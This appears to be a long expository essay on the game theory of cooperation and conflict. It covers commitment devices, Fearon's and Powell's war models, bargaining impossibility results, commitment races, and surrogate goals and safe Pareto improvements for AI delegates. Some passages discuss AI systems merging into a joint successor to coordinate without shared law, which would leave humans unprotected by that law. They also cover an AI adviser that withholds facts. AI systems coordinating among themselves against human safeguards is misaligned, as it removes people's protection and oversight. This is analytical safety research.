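Capability helps with much of this. Skilled planners can foresee how a betrayal will hurt them ten years later, though how much they care depends on their goals. They can also detect breaches sooner, make fewer false accusations and write contracts that cover more contingencies. But none of this penalizes a breach. Suppose a court catches a fraction $d$ of the free riders in the public goods game and fines each of them an amount $F$. The fine deters free riding only if $dF$ is at least 12. If the court catches half of them, the fine must be at least 24. Perfect detection reduces this to 12, but without a fine it deters nobody. Similarly, a perfectly drafted contract doesn't deter breaches if nobody will enforce it.

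Dafoe and colleagues list commitment and institutions as requirements for cooperation, separate from understanding and communication. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the drivers behind. The waiting driver would let them pass if they could promise not to take the space. Everyone understands the proposal, but the waiting driver has no reason to believe the promise.

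Walking away is a sanction that needs no enforcer, but it does not by itself secure cooperation. Suppose either player can call off the prisoner's dilemma, leaving both with 2. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect would rather leave. But a player who expects cooperation still does better by defecting, so both may leave and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Refusing to deal with cheats works better in a repeated game, where a cheat who loses a partner also loses later gains.

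### Promises that depend on each other

Conditional commitment can replace repetition. A commitment device is anything that fixes a player's conduct in advance, such as the lawyers in the divorce example. The natural choice, a device that cooperates if and only if the other side's does, may not determine what the players do. If both sides promise to match each other, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which is also impossible.

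Their solution is for each device to respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. The rule becomes "cooperate if the other side has chosen this same device, and otherwise defect", which always gives a definite answer. As with the flexible lawyers, neither player gains by switching. In their example, the device never does worse than the alternatives. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects and gets 5 with the payoffs above. So a self-interested player has good reason to adopt the device if it is free and reliable, but the difficulty is getting one.

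The general theorem assumes complete information, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs and what every device would do. Private facts raise a separate problem. The theorem also requires that each device can identify the other and that owners cannot override their devices. Some outcomes also require a lottery, which the players can run without a referee. For example, two parents could each seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, with one getting custody if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Either parent can make the odds even by choosing at random, whatever the other does. Kalai and colleagues say the same technique works for more than two players if those who punish a defector can coordinate.

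An ordinary signed contract is one such device, because each party's signature takes effect only if the other signs too. But it depends on a legal system, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether the players could create such devices themselves or would need an outside body to provide them. Shops can also use commitments to solve their dilemma at their customers' expense. Kalai and colleagues mention that shops' promises to match any competitor's price can keep prices at the monopoly level, because no shop then gains by undercutting the others.

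### Merging into a joint successor

Wei Dai has proposed a way for AI systems to do without an outside enforcer. In 2008, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two companies that want to work together. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that, but managers and employees of the merged company may still pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could avoid this cost too, by building a third system that maximizes a weighted average of their goals,

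$$U = wU_A + (1-w)U_B,$$

and handing over everything they own. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a successor with equal weights values mutual cooperation at 3, one-sided defection at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1, so it cooperates on behalf of both. But if A's weight is above 0.6, the successor prefers to have A's side exploit B's. B would then get 0 and should refuse to merge. Choosing weights is harder still when a prize can't be divided. Two parties might agree to toss a coin for it, but a successor that gives A even slightly more weight will always prefer to give A the prize. Later that year, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, made the more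 general argument that two agents who are rational by the standards of decision theory may agree only to a successor that is not rational by those standards.

A party might also help to build the successor and then keep its own assets. Defenders of the proposal answer that if B fails to hand over its assets, the successor could act exactly as A would have acted, and vice versa, so neither party loses by going first. This works in theory, but it assumes that both parties can inspect the successor reliably and that control of the assets really passes to it.

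Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. One critic replied that an AI's goals may be spread through a neural network rather than held in a separate component that anyone could extract and average. Dai answered that the systems would only have to isolate the parts that encode their goals, and that systems able to do this would outcompete those that could not. That is plausible if a system can have separable goals without losing much of its other abilities, but nobody in the exchange showed that it can. Others doubted that inspection would work, because an AI could choose which code to reveal. An AI that can copy itself anywhere may also be harder to punish than a person.

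The economist Robin Hanson objected that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Hi-Lo and the stag hunt support him in principle. Dai replied that most of the difficulty of coordinating in practice comes from differing values, and pointed to large companies, where everyone might gain from a deal to stop shirking and office politics but nobody can enforce one. He also argued more broadly that designers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour the minds that coordinate well. This is a reason to expect better coordination eventually, but we cannot infer from it when the necessary tools will arrive.

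The dispute affects whether law would restrain AI systems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system and so would not rob or kill humans, since doing so would undermine it. But Dai's argument implies that if AI systems can keep the peace among themselves by merging, they do not need shared laws for that purpose, and humans cannot count on those laws for protection.

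Agents that could eventually build such tools might still fight before they have them. Clifton suggests that making a more transparent successor may take too long for an agent in a close contest. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify with reasonable effort. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design a successor.

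## Bargaining with private information

Two parties who would keep any deal they made can still fail to reach one, because neither is sure what the other would accept. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard model of this problem for states on the brink of war. Its first result is that there is always a deal both states would accept.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and let $x$ be A's share in a settlement. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$, and the war costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$ whoever wins. A then expects $p - c_A$ from war and prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects $1 - p - c_B$, so B prefers any settlement that gives A less than $p + c_B$. Both therefore prefer peace if

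$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so it exists whenever war is costly to either side. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a country with little interest in the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

The model rules out a popular explanation of war, that each side expected to gain from it. Each may expect war to beat the status quo, but that doesn't explain why they didn't agree on a settlement both preferred to war. Fearon's result assumes that the parties can divide the prize (the next section covers prizes they can't divide), that neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and that both know there is one true $p$, even if their estimates differ.

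Two sides can fail to see the bargaining range when they disagree about who would win. If the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 20 and each is certain it would win, each will hold out for 80. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in arguing that two rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. So if their estimates differ, either someone has reasoned badly, which the capability test would correct, or someone knows something the other doesn't. Fearon concludes that ignorance is not a full explanation, because the two sides could share what they know and would then both see the deals that beat war. We also need to know what stops them from sharing it.

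### A gamble worth taking

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and would lose 10 from fighting whether or not it won, so war is worth 50 to A. B would lose either 5 or 25 from fighting, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

| | B's value for war | A demands 65 | A demands 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost B (loses 5) | 35 | Accepts, gets 35 | Fights, gets 35 |
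| High-cost B (loses 25) | 15 | Accepts, gets 35 | Accepts, gets 15 |

B accepts if it is indifferent. If A believes that B has high costs with probability $q$, A expects $85q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 35q$ from demanding 85. This is more than 65 if $q$ is above 3/7, about 43 percent. If $q$ is one half, A expects 67.5 from demanding 85, so it makes that demand and ends up at war half the time.

Neither side has made a mistake. A knows the odds and has weighed them correctly, so a cleverer A would also demand 85. Yet each war wastes 15, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Compared with demanding 65, demanding 85 leaves A 2.5 better off and B 10 worse off on average.

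A is less willing to gamble when war would cost it more. If war cost A 40 instead of 10, A would gamble only if $q$ were above 69 percent. The risk of war also arises when B has more than two possible types. If B's cost were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and A's were still 10, A's best demand would be 70 and war would follow one time in three. Fearon proves that under broad conditions A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's costs are small enough.

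A can't find out whether B's costs are low by starting at 85 and coming down to 65 if B refuses. A low-cost B would refuse 85, but so would a high-cost B that expects A to come down.

### Why B cannot simply say which type it is

A low-cost B could announce that its costs are low. If A believed this, it would demand 65 and there would be no war. But a high-cost B would make the same announcement, because being believed would raise its share from 15 to 35. Since both types would make the announcement, A still puts $q$ at one half.

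Fearon proves this for any number of types and messages. If sending a message does not itself change either side's payoff, and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. In the stag hunt, a message could still work if enough of the speakers intended to keep their word, but here every high-cost B gains by lying.

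A state can show its willingness to fight more credibly through costly signals. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved empty. Such a signal is informative only if a less determined state might not send it. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition, because a state that is ready to fight has less to fear from them. A state may therefore rationally risk war to show that it isn't bluffing, which Fearon notes can raise the overall risk of war. A state with several rivals may also fight over something minor so that the others don't conclude that it has a lot to lose from war.

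In the example, though, a low-cost B would not give up anything to be believed. It gets 35 whether it accepts the smaller demand or fights, so A would keep the entire gain from knowing the truth.

### No bargaining procedure solves the general problem

A different procedure would prevent war in this example. If the rules divided the prize 60–40, in line with the odds of winning, both sides would prefer that to war whatever their costs. Someone would have to impose this rule, because A expects 67.5 from gambling on a demand and would do that instead if it could.

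It would not always work if B's secret were its strength. Suppose A would beat a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4, both types are equally likely, and war costs each side 5. A expects 55 from war on average, and a strong B also expects 55. No single division of the 100 at stake gives both 55. Guaranteeing peace would require giving a strong B more than a weak one, but then a weak B would claim to be strong. No procedure that relies on B's word can guarantee peace here, however well the parties reason.

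Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved a general result of this kind for trade. A seller owns an object, a buyer may want it, and each knows only their own value for it. Babaioff, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, list four properties that no procedure can combine in this setting:

- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then
- neither party expects to lose by taking part
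- each party does best by reporting their value honestly
- nobody outside has to put in money.

The theorem applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes this condition when restating the theorem. If the seller's value were always below 0.4 and the buyer's always above 0.6, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5. The 60–40 split works for the same reason.

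In one procedure, the buyer pays the value that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. Neither can get a better price by lying, so both report honestly, and they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. But if the buyer's value is 0.7 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.7. A third party has to supply the other 0.2, which equals the whole gain from the trade. Any other efficient procedure in which both would willingly take part and report honestly needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

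In the standard case, both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Perfectly efficient trade would then yield an average surplus of 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which yields

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two values. The traders lose about 16 percent of the possible surplus and 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, all of them ones with small gains.

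Myerson and Satterthwaite note that a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches this maximum. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and a seller with value $v$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{4}$. A buyer with value 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would produce a total gain of 0.2.

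Two naive traders who named their true values would capture the full 1/6. Once they see that each can gain by shading their price, together they lose some of it, so this is another case in which better reasoning makes the outcome worse.

### Proof and unraveling

Evidence that B can't fake would help. Clifton traces the classic argument for optimism to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose B's cost of war is 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25, B can prove the figure for free, and A treats a B with lower costs at least slightly better. A B with a cost of 5 will prove it to avoid being lumped in with the rest. A then knows that a silent B has a cost of at least 10, so a B with a cost of 10 has a reason to prove its figure too. The same reasoning applies to 15 and then 20. Only a B with a cost of 25 has nothing to gain from proving its figure, and A can identify it by its silence. Economists call this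 unraveling. If it works, B's ability to prove its cost is enough for A to learn it.

The argument holds only if A rewards proof. In the example with two types, A could let a B that proves its low costs keep 36 instead of 35. At even odds, A would then average 74.5 instead of 67.5, and there would be no wars. But A would have to keep this promise after seeing the proof, when it would rather demand 65. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the informed side does not want to reveal itself fully because the other side would then take all the surplus. It finds that being able to disclose can leave the informed side worse off. In the example here, this happens to high-cost B when $q$ is 0.3. Without disclosure, A demands 65 from everyone and high-cost B gets 35. Once low-cost Bs prove their type, high-cost B gets 15.

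Unraveling can also fail when proving one fact reveals another that a rival can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war. One has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival knows neither which place it is nor how strong the country's army is. The rival would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so at even odds it attacks neither. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and if its rival thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war. Clifton notes that unraveling would work again if the country could prove its strength and reveal nothing else.

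Some facts may take too many resources to prove. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing a complex civilization is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it. If A isn't sure that B can prove its type, A can't tell whether B is staying silent to hide its type or because it can't prove it.

### Disclosure with conditions

The country with the weak point would accept inspection if the inspectors' government were bound not to exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton's commitment devices use this idea. Each party submits a device that reveals its private information only if the others have submitted matching devices. If all the devices match, they carry out an agreed plan that depends on the information revealed. If one party submits something else, the others punish it without revealing anything to it.

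Such devices make an efficient equilibrium possible. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that the procedure must give people an incentive to report their private information honestly. The devices verify that information, so the incentive is unnecessary.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions listed earlier, such as reliable commitments and unfakeable disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton also sketch how programs that read each other's code could replace the devices. If each program waited for the other to disclose, neither would ever finish, so each discloses unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$. A cheat can exploit this, but if $\epsilon$ is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

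A party that shows its code may also reveal its secrets, which is a harder problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only what both sides' devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that separately trained systems might not understand one another's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Such tools also require actions that the capability test does not give the parties.

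### When knowing more makes things worse

Without proof, A can still study B's budgets, troop movements and past behaviour, and a more capable A will draw better conclusions from them. The wars in the example would end if A could infer B's type perfectly, but an improvement that falls short of this can cause wars. The table shows how often A and B fight when A makes its best demand, under different assumptions about what A can learn. A reading that is "70% accurate" identifies each type correctly 70 percent of the time. In the rows about proof, A gives one extra unit to a B that proves its costs are low.

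| What A can learn about B | Wars if 30% of Bs have high costs | Wars if 50% of Bs have high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| A 60% accurate reading | 0% | 20% |
| A 70% accurate reading | 21% | 15% |
| A 90% accurate reading | 7% | 5% |
| Proof from half of the low-cost Bs | 35% | 25% |
| Proof from all low-cost Bs | 0% | 0% |

If half of all Bs have high costs, any of these improvements reduces the number of wars. If only 30 percent do, A plays safe without further information. A 70 percent accurate reading that B has high costs raises A's estimate from 30 to 50 percent, enough to make it gamble. Proof from half of the low-cost Bs has a similar effect, because A then thinks the rest are more likely to have high costs. Clifton argues more generally that small improvements in disclosure or commitment could worsen conflict even if perfect versions would end it.

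The capability test also makes B better at hiding its type. When A can't read B's type and plays safe, a high-cost B gets 35 anyway and has no reason to hide. Once A can read it, a high-cost B gains up to 20 by passing for a low-cost B, so better detection gives B a reason to get better at concealment. It is unclear whether detection or concealment would improve more, and if they kept pace with each other, A could be left with the sort of middling accuracy that causes wars.

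Skill at producing evidence can also make that evidence less convincing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who announces one test, then may secretly run more and choose which results to show. The sender does worse than it would if it could commit to the announced test alone, provided that the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could run and that the sender could gain by picking results.

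Information can harm the party that receives it, because others may react to the fact that the party has it. A person acting alone never loses by having free information, since they can ignore it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which an informed AI advises a "defender" who faces an "attacker". In one, the defender can guess which of two states the world is in or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without advice the defender declines, the attacker responds with the option that suits the defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. A private tip from the AI makes guessing safe, but the attacker expects the tip and switches to its other option, and the defender gets 2.

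Their other example of this kind depends on unraveling. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove which. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launch a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
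| Hold back | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best with a minor attack. With it, a strong defender uses the AI to prove its strength, which deters the attack. The attacker then takes any defender that offers no proof to be weak and launches a major attack on it. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

An AI adviser can also help one player by withholding some facts. In a third game, the defender and the attacker each get 1/2 whether the AI tells them both everything or nothing. If it reveals the facts that the defender can use and withholds those that the attacker could use, the defender gets 3/4 and the attacker gets 1/4.

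Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist, but not that they are common. In both games where advice hurts the defender, the harm would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. It can't, because once it knows that the defender is strong, or which guess is right, speaking up is best for the defender.

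## Shifting power, first strikes and incompatible commitments

Two states can go to war even if neither has any secrets. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models war under complete information and traces it to power that shifts too quickly. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to be generous later, so its rival attacks before losing its advantage.

### A promise that B would break

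Suppose A and B have an income of 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.7 but a war tomorrow with probability 0.3. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 | 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 |
| A deal that both prefer to war today | 100 today + 35 tomorrow = 135 | 65 tomorrow |
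| What happens if A accepts the deal | 100 today + 20 tomorrow = 120 | 80 tomorrow |

The deal fails because B will have reason to break its promise tomorrow. By then A could get only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so if B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 20 instead of the promised 35. B can't make up the difference in advance, since A already gets all of today's income. A therefore expects a total of 120 from the deal and fights, because fighting yields 130. B ends up with 50 instead of 65, so B also loses because it can't commit to its promise.

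A might have kept the peace if it had understood its situation less well. Suppose A thinks its strength will decline with probability $s$ and otherwise stay the same, in which case fighting tomorrow would be worth 60. Peace is then worth $100 + 20s + 60(1-s) = 160 - 40s$, and A attacks only if $s$ is above 3/4. If A thinks the decline is as likely as not, it expects 140 from peace and does not attack, but if it is certain of the decline, it does. Similarly, A would accept the deal if it thought B more than two-thirds likely to keep its word, so A is more likely to fight if it understands B's incentives than if it trusts B. Better forecasts can also prevent wars by reassuring a state that wrongly expects to decline, but when the decline is real, they make this war more certain.

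### How large a shift causes war

The war in the example depends on B making tomorrow's offer. If A made it, A could demand 40, because B would get only 60 from fighting. A could then expect up to 140 and would not attack. But if A's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.1, B would get 80 from fighting and A could keep at most 20 even if it made the offer, so A would attack today however the two sides bargained.

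Powell's general condition covers cases of this kind. Let $M_A(t)$ and $M_B(t)$ be what each side can secure by fighting at time $t$, let $V$ be the value of everything still to be divided, and let $\delta$ be the weight that both place on the next period. If B is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

$$\delta M_B(t+1) - M_B(t) > V - [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].$$

The left side is how much B's fighting position improves over one period, and the right side is how much a war today would waste. In the example, war wastes 20. B's position improves by 10 if A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, and by 30 if it falls to 0.1.

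Patience, which made cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, can cause war here. Suppose the income continues forever and war destroys a fraction $d$ of it. Powell shows that sufficiently patient states fight if A's chance of winning is about to drop by some amount $\Delta$ with $\Delta(1-d) > d$. The condition holds for drops above about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the income, and above 25 points if it destroys a fifth. With a drop from 0.7 to 0.3 and a war that destroys a tenth, A attacks if $\delta$ is above about 0.59, even if A makes all the offers. If A is less patient, it prefers to take today's income and accept a worse position later.

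States can also shift power by bargaining over something that makes its owner stronger, such as a mountain pass. Fearon found that if power changes smoothly with territory, the stronger side takes a series of small slices, none of which makes it worthwhile for the other side to fight. In Powell's version, war becomes certain only if one slice changes the chance of winning by at least $d/(1-d)$, which is again about 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth.

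The same problem can arise within a country. A government may fight because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would prefer a settlement. Its domestic rivals would gain by compensating it for settling, but once in office they would have no reason to do so.

Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power. Suppose two equal states each get 50 a year and must each spend 20 of it to deter the other, leaving 30. A war would destroy a fifth of their combined income, but the winner would take the remaining 80 a year and no longer have to spend on deterrence. An even chance of winning 80 is worth 40, which is more than the 30 each state keeps under deterrence, so both prefer war. Both would rather disarm and keep their 50, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

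### First strikes and indivisible prizes

Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is worth 55 to either side, and no division of 100 gives both of them at least 55. If A attacks first, A expects 55 and B expects 25, so both would still prefer a division that gives 60 to A and 40 to B. But B could accept that division and then attack first, which would give B an expected 55 instead of 40.

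A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe it as strategically equivalent to a decline caused by a rival's faster economic or military growth. Better reasoning would not change the attacker's odds of winning, but forces that could survive a surprise attack would lower them. With these costs, an even split becomes safe once the attacker's chance of winning is no higher than 60 percent.

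Indivisible prizes, such as a holy site that neither side will share, raise the same problem of keeping promises. Powell concludes that a bargain better than war exists even for states that enjoy risk, because they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and take the same gamble without the destruction. But as with the earlier coin toss, the loser may do better by fighting than by accepting the result. Parties to a lawsuit can use binding arbitration because a court will enforce it, but states often have no such court.

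### Demands that nobody can withdraw

Binding promises would prevent all of these wars, but an agent able to make such promises can usually commit itself to demands as well.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each must commit to a minimum share before learning the other's commitment. If their demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Each thinks the other will demand 30 with probability 0.8 and 50 otherwise. Each therefore expects to get 50 by demanding 50, but an average of 0.8 × 70 = 56 by demanding 70. Both commit to 70 and get nothing. Incompatible commitments are binding demands like these, which are made separately and cannot both be met.

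Both sides had the wrong beliefs, and better reasoning would not necessarily have corrected them. If A realizes that B is making the same calculation, A should expect B to demand 70 and should settle for 30. But B can reason this way too, and if B will settle for 30, A should demand 70. The pairs 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70 are all equilibria. In another equilibrium, each side randomizes among the three demands and knows the other's probabilities exactly. They still clash about 30 percent of the time, and each averages only 30, which either could have guaranteed by demanding 30.

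An agent that expects others to commit has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats, however unfair. If B has not yet committed when it learns that A has committed to taking 70, B will settle for the remaining 30. The outcome depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on who commits first in time. Both would benefit from thinking longer before committing, yet each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less.

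Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent agents may fail to see this coming, because the race could push them to commit before they are wise enough, though he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist influence by committing before it simulated its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

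Reading each other's code does not remove the risk either. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency helps agents verify cooperative commitments but also makes aggressive ones more credible, and so more attractive. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

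### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a threat. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose each player gets 10 from attending their favourite concert together, 7 from attending the other one together, and nothing from going alone. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their favourite with probability 10/17. They meet only 48 percent of the time and average 4.1 each, although either could have had 7 by joining the other. Bringing their preferences closer together barely raises the chance of meeting in this equilibrium. They meet 44 percent of the time with the earlier payoffs of 2 and 1, and still less than half the time with payoffs of 10 and 9.9.

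Agents that shared a standard of fairness would know what to do, but there are several reasonable standards. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each modified themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of bullying. Suppose the two systems, A and B, must divide 100 barrels of water. A could use all of them and B at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could use, which is 67 for A and 33 for B. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands 67 and B demands 50, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

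Very capable negotiators might try to agree on a rule first. Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this only moves the problem up a level. A does better under one rule and B under the other, so choosing a rule is another game of Bach or Stravinsky, as is choosing a method for choosing rules. He calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Priors, the probabilities agents hold before seeing any evidence, raise the same difficulty. If A's threat is credible under A's prior but looks like a bluff under B's, the two may fight, and no principle of rationality selects one prior for both. An agent could avoid clashes by accepting every efficient offer, but others would then exploit it.

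Torges considers the reply that reasonable agents might discuss what makes a rule fair and agree on one. The water example gives this some support. Suppose A and B treat their two proposals as the ends of a new bargaining range and each applies its own rule again. B still proposes 50–50, but the most B could now get is 50 and the most A could get is 67, so A's rule gives A only 57. Another round reduces this to 53, and the gap keeps shrinking. But A loses by using this procedure, so it has a reason to suggest a different one. Torges claims only that training may not produce agents that reason this way, not that agreement is impossible.

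He adds that today's developers may find it easier to agree than their more capable successors, because they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. If both players in Bach or Stravinsky had an even chance of being the one who prefers Bach, each would expect 8.5 from either concert and would care only about choosing the same one. With better foresight, they would know who preferred which concert and would disagree about where to go.

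### Making clashes less costly

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding incompatible demands might still limit the damage. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which a clash at one level sends the parties to another bargaining process at the next. For example, A and B could each demand 70 but add that they will split the 100 evenly if their demands clash. They will clash again unless both include this clause and their fallback rules match. The clause also makes the original demand more tempting. With the beliefs above, committing to 70 is now worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 instead of 56.

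Surrogate goals are meant to make a threat harmless if someone carries it out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann coined the term in 2017. Suppose A expects an extortionist to demand money by threatening to burn down A's factory. A could hand its bargaining to an AI delegate that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as simulating clouds, than about protecting the factory. The extortionist would then do better to threaten to simulate clouds, and if the delegate refused to pay, the factory would survive. This works only if the extortionist can verify that the delegate has this goal and finds the new threat no harder to carry out. The delegate must also give in about as readily as A would have, since an extortionist who expects to gain less from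 the new threat will go back to threatening the factory.

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalize this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. Each commission can either send troops to demand the desert or yield it, and war follows if both send troops. The countries could instead tell their commissions to make demands without raising armies, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem and should make the same choices, but no one is killed if their demands conflict.

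Formally, let $\Pi(G)$ be the outcome when the delegates play game $G$, and let $\mathbf{u}$ list the original parties' payoffs. A new game $G'$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $G$ if

$$\mathbf{u}(\Pi(G')) \ge \mathbf{u}(\Pi(G))$$

for every party, with certainty. The parties don't need to predict how the delegates will play $G$. They do need instructions that are binding, visible to both sides and conditional on each other. They must also assume that the delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

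Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show why it helps if an agreement doesn't depend on predicting what the players would do without it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. With the payoffs below, A and B could commit to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects 5 without the agreement and rejects it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead treat "dare" and "swerve" as tokens. The players first bind themselves to what they will do for each pair of tokens, and then each chooses a token.

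| Choices | Chicken (A, B) | Token version (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token version is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives have the same structure and nobody does worse. The extra value comes from an option that B would never normally use, which gives A 8 and B nothing. If A's token is "dare" and B's is "swerve", B uses this option and A pays B 3. If both choose "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash, and otherwise both swerve. Agreeing never to crash would avoid more losses, but it would make daring safer, so the players could no longer expect the game to go as it would have before.

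A safety net can also encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate after a clash and guarantee each side at least what it would have got by accepting the other's demand. If A and B are dividing 100 and both demand 70, each gets at least 30 instead of nothing. But A might then raise its demand to 90. If B asks for only 30, A still gets at least 70, while B is guaranteed only 10. DiGiovanni therefore expects B to take part only if this doesn't lead A to demand more. To check that, B may have to verify what A would have demanded otherwise.

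The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. After two demands of 70, the guarantees use up only 60 of the 100, so A and B still have to divide the other 40. This is the original bargaining problem again, except that they lose 40 instead of 100 if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which agents would each choose the same improvement, but these include that the agents commit simultaneously and don't expect others to punish them for taking part.

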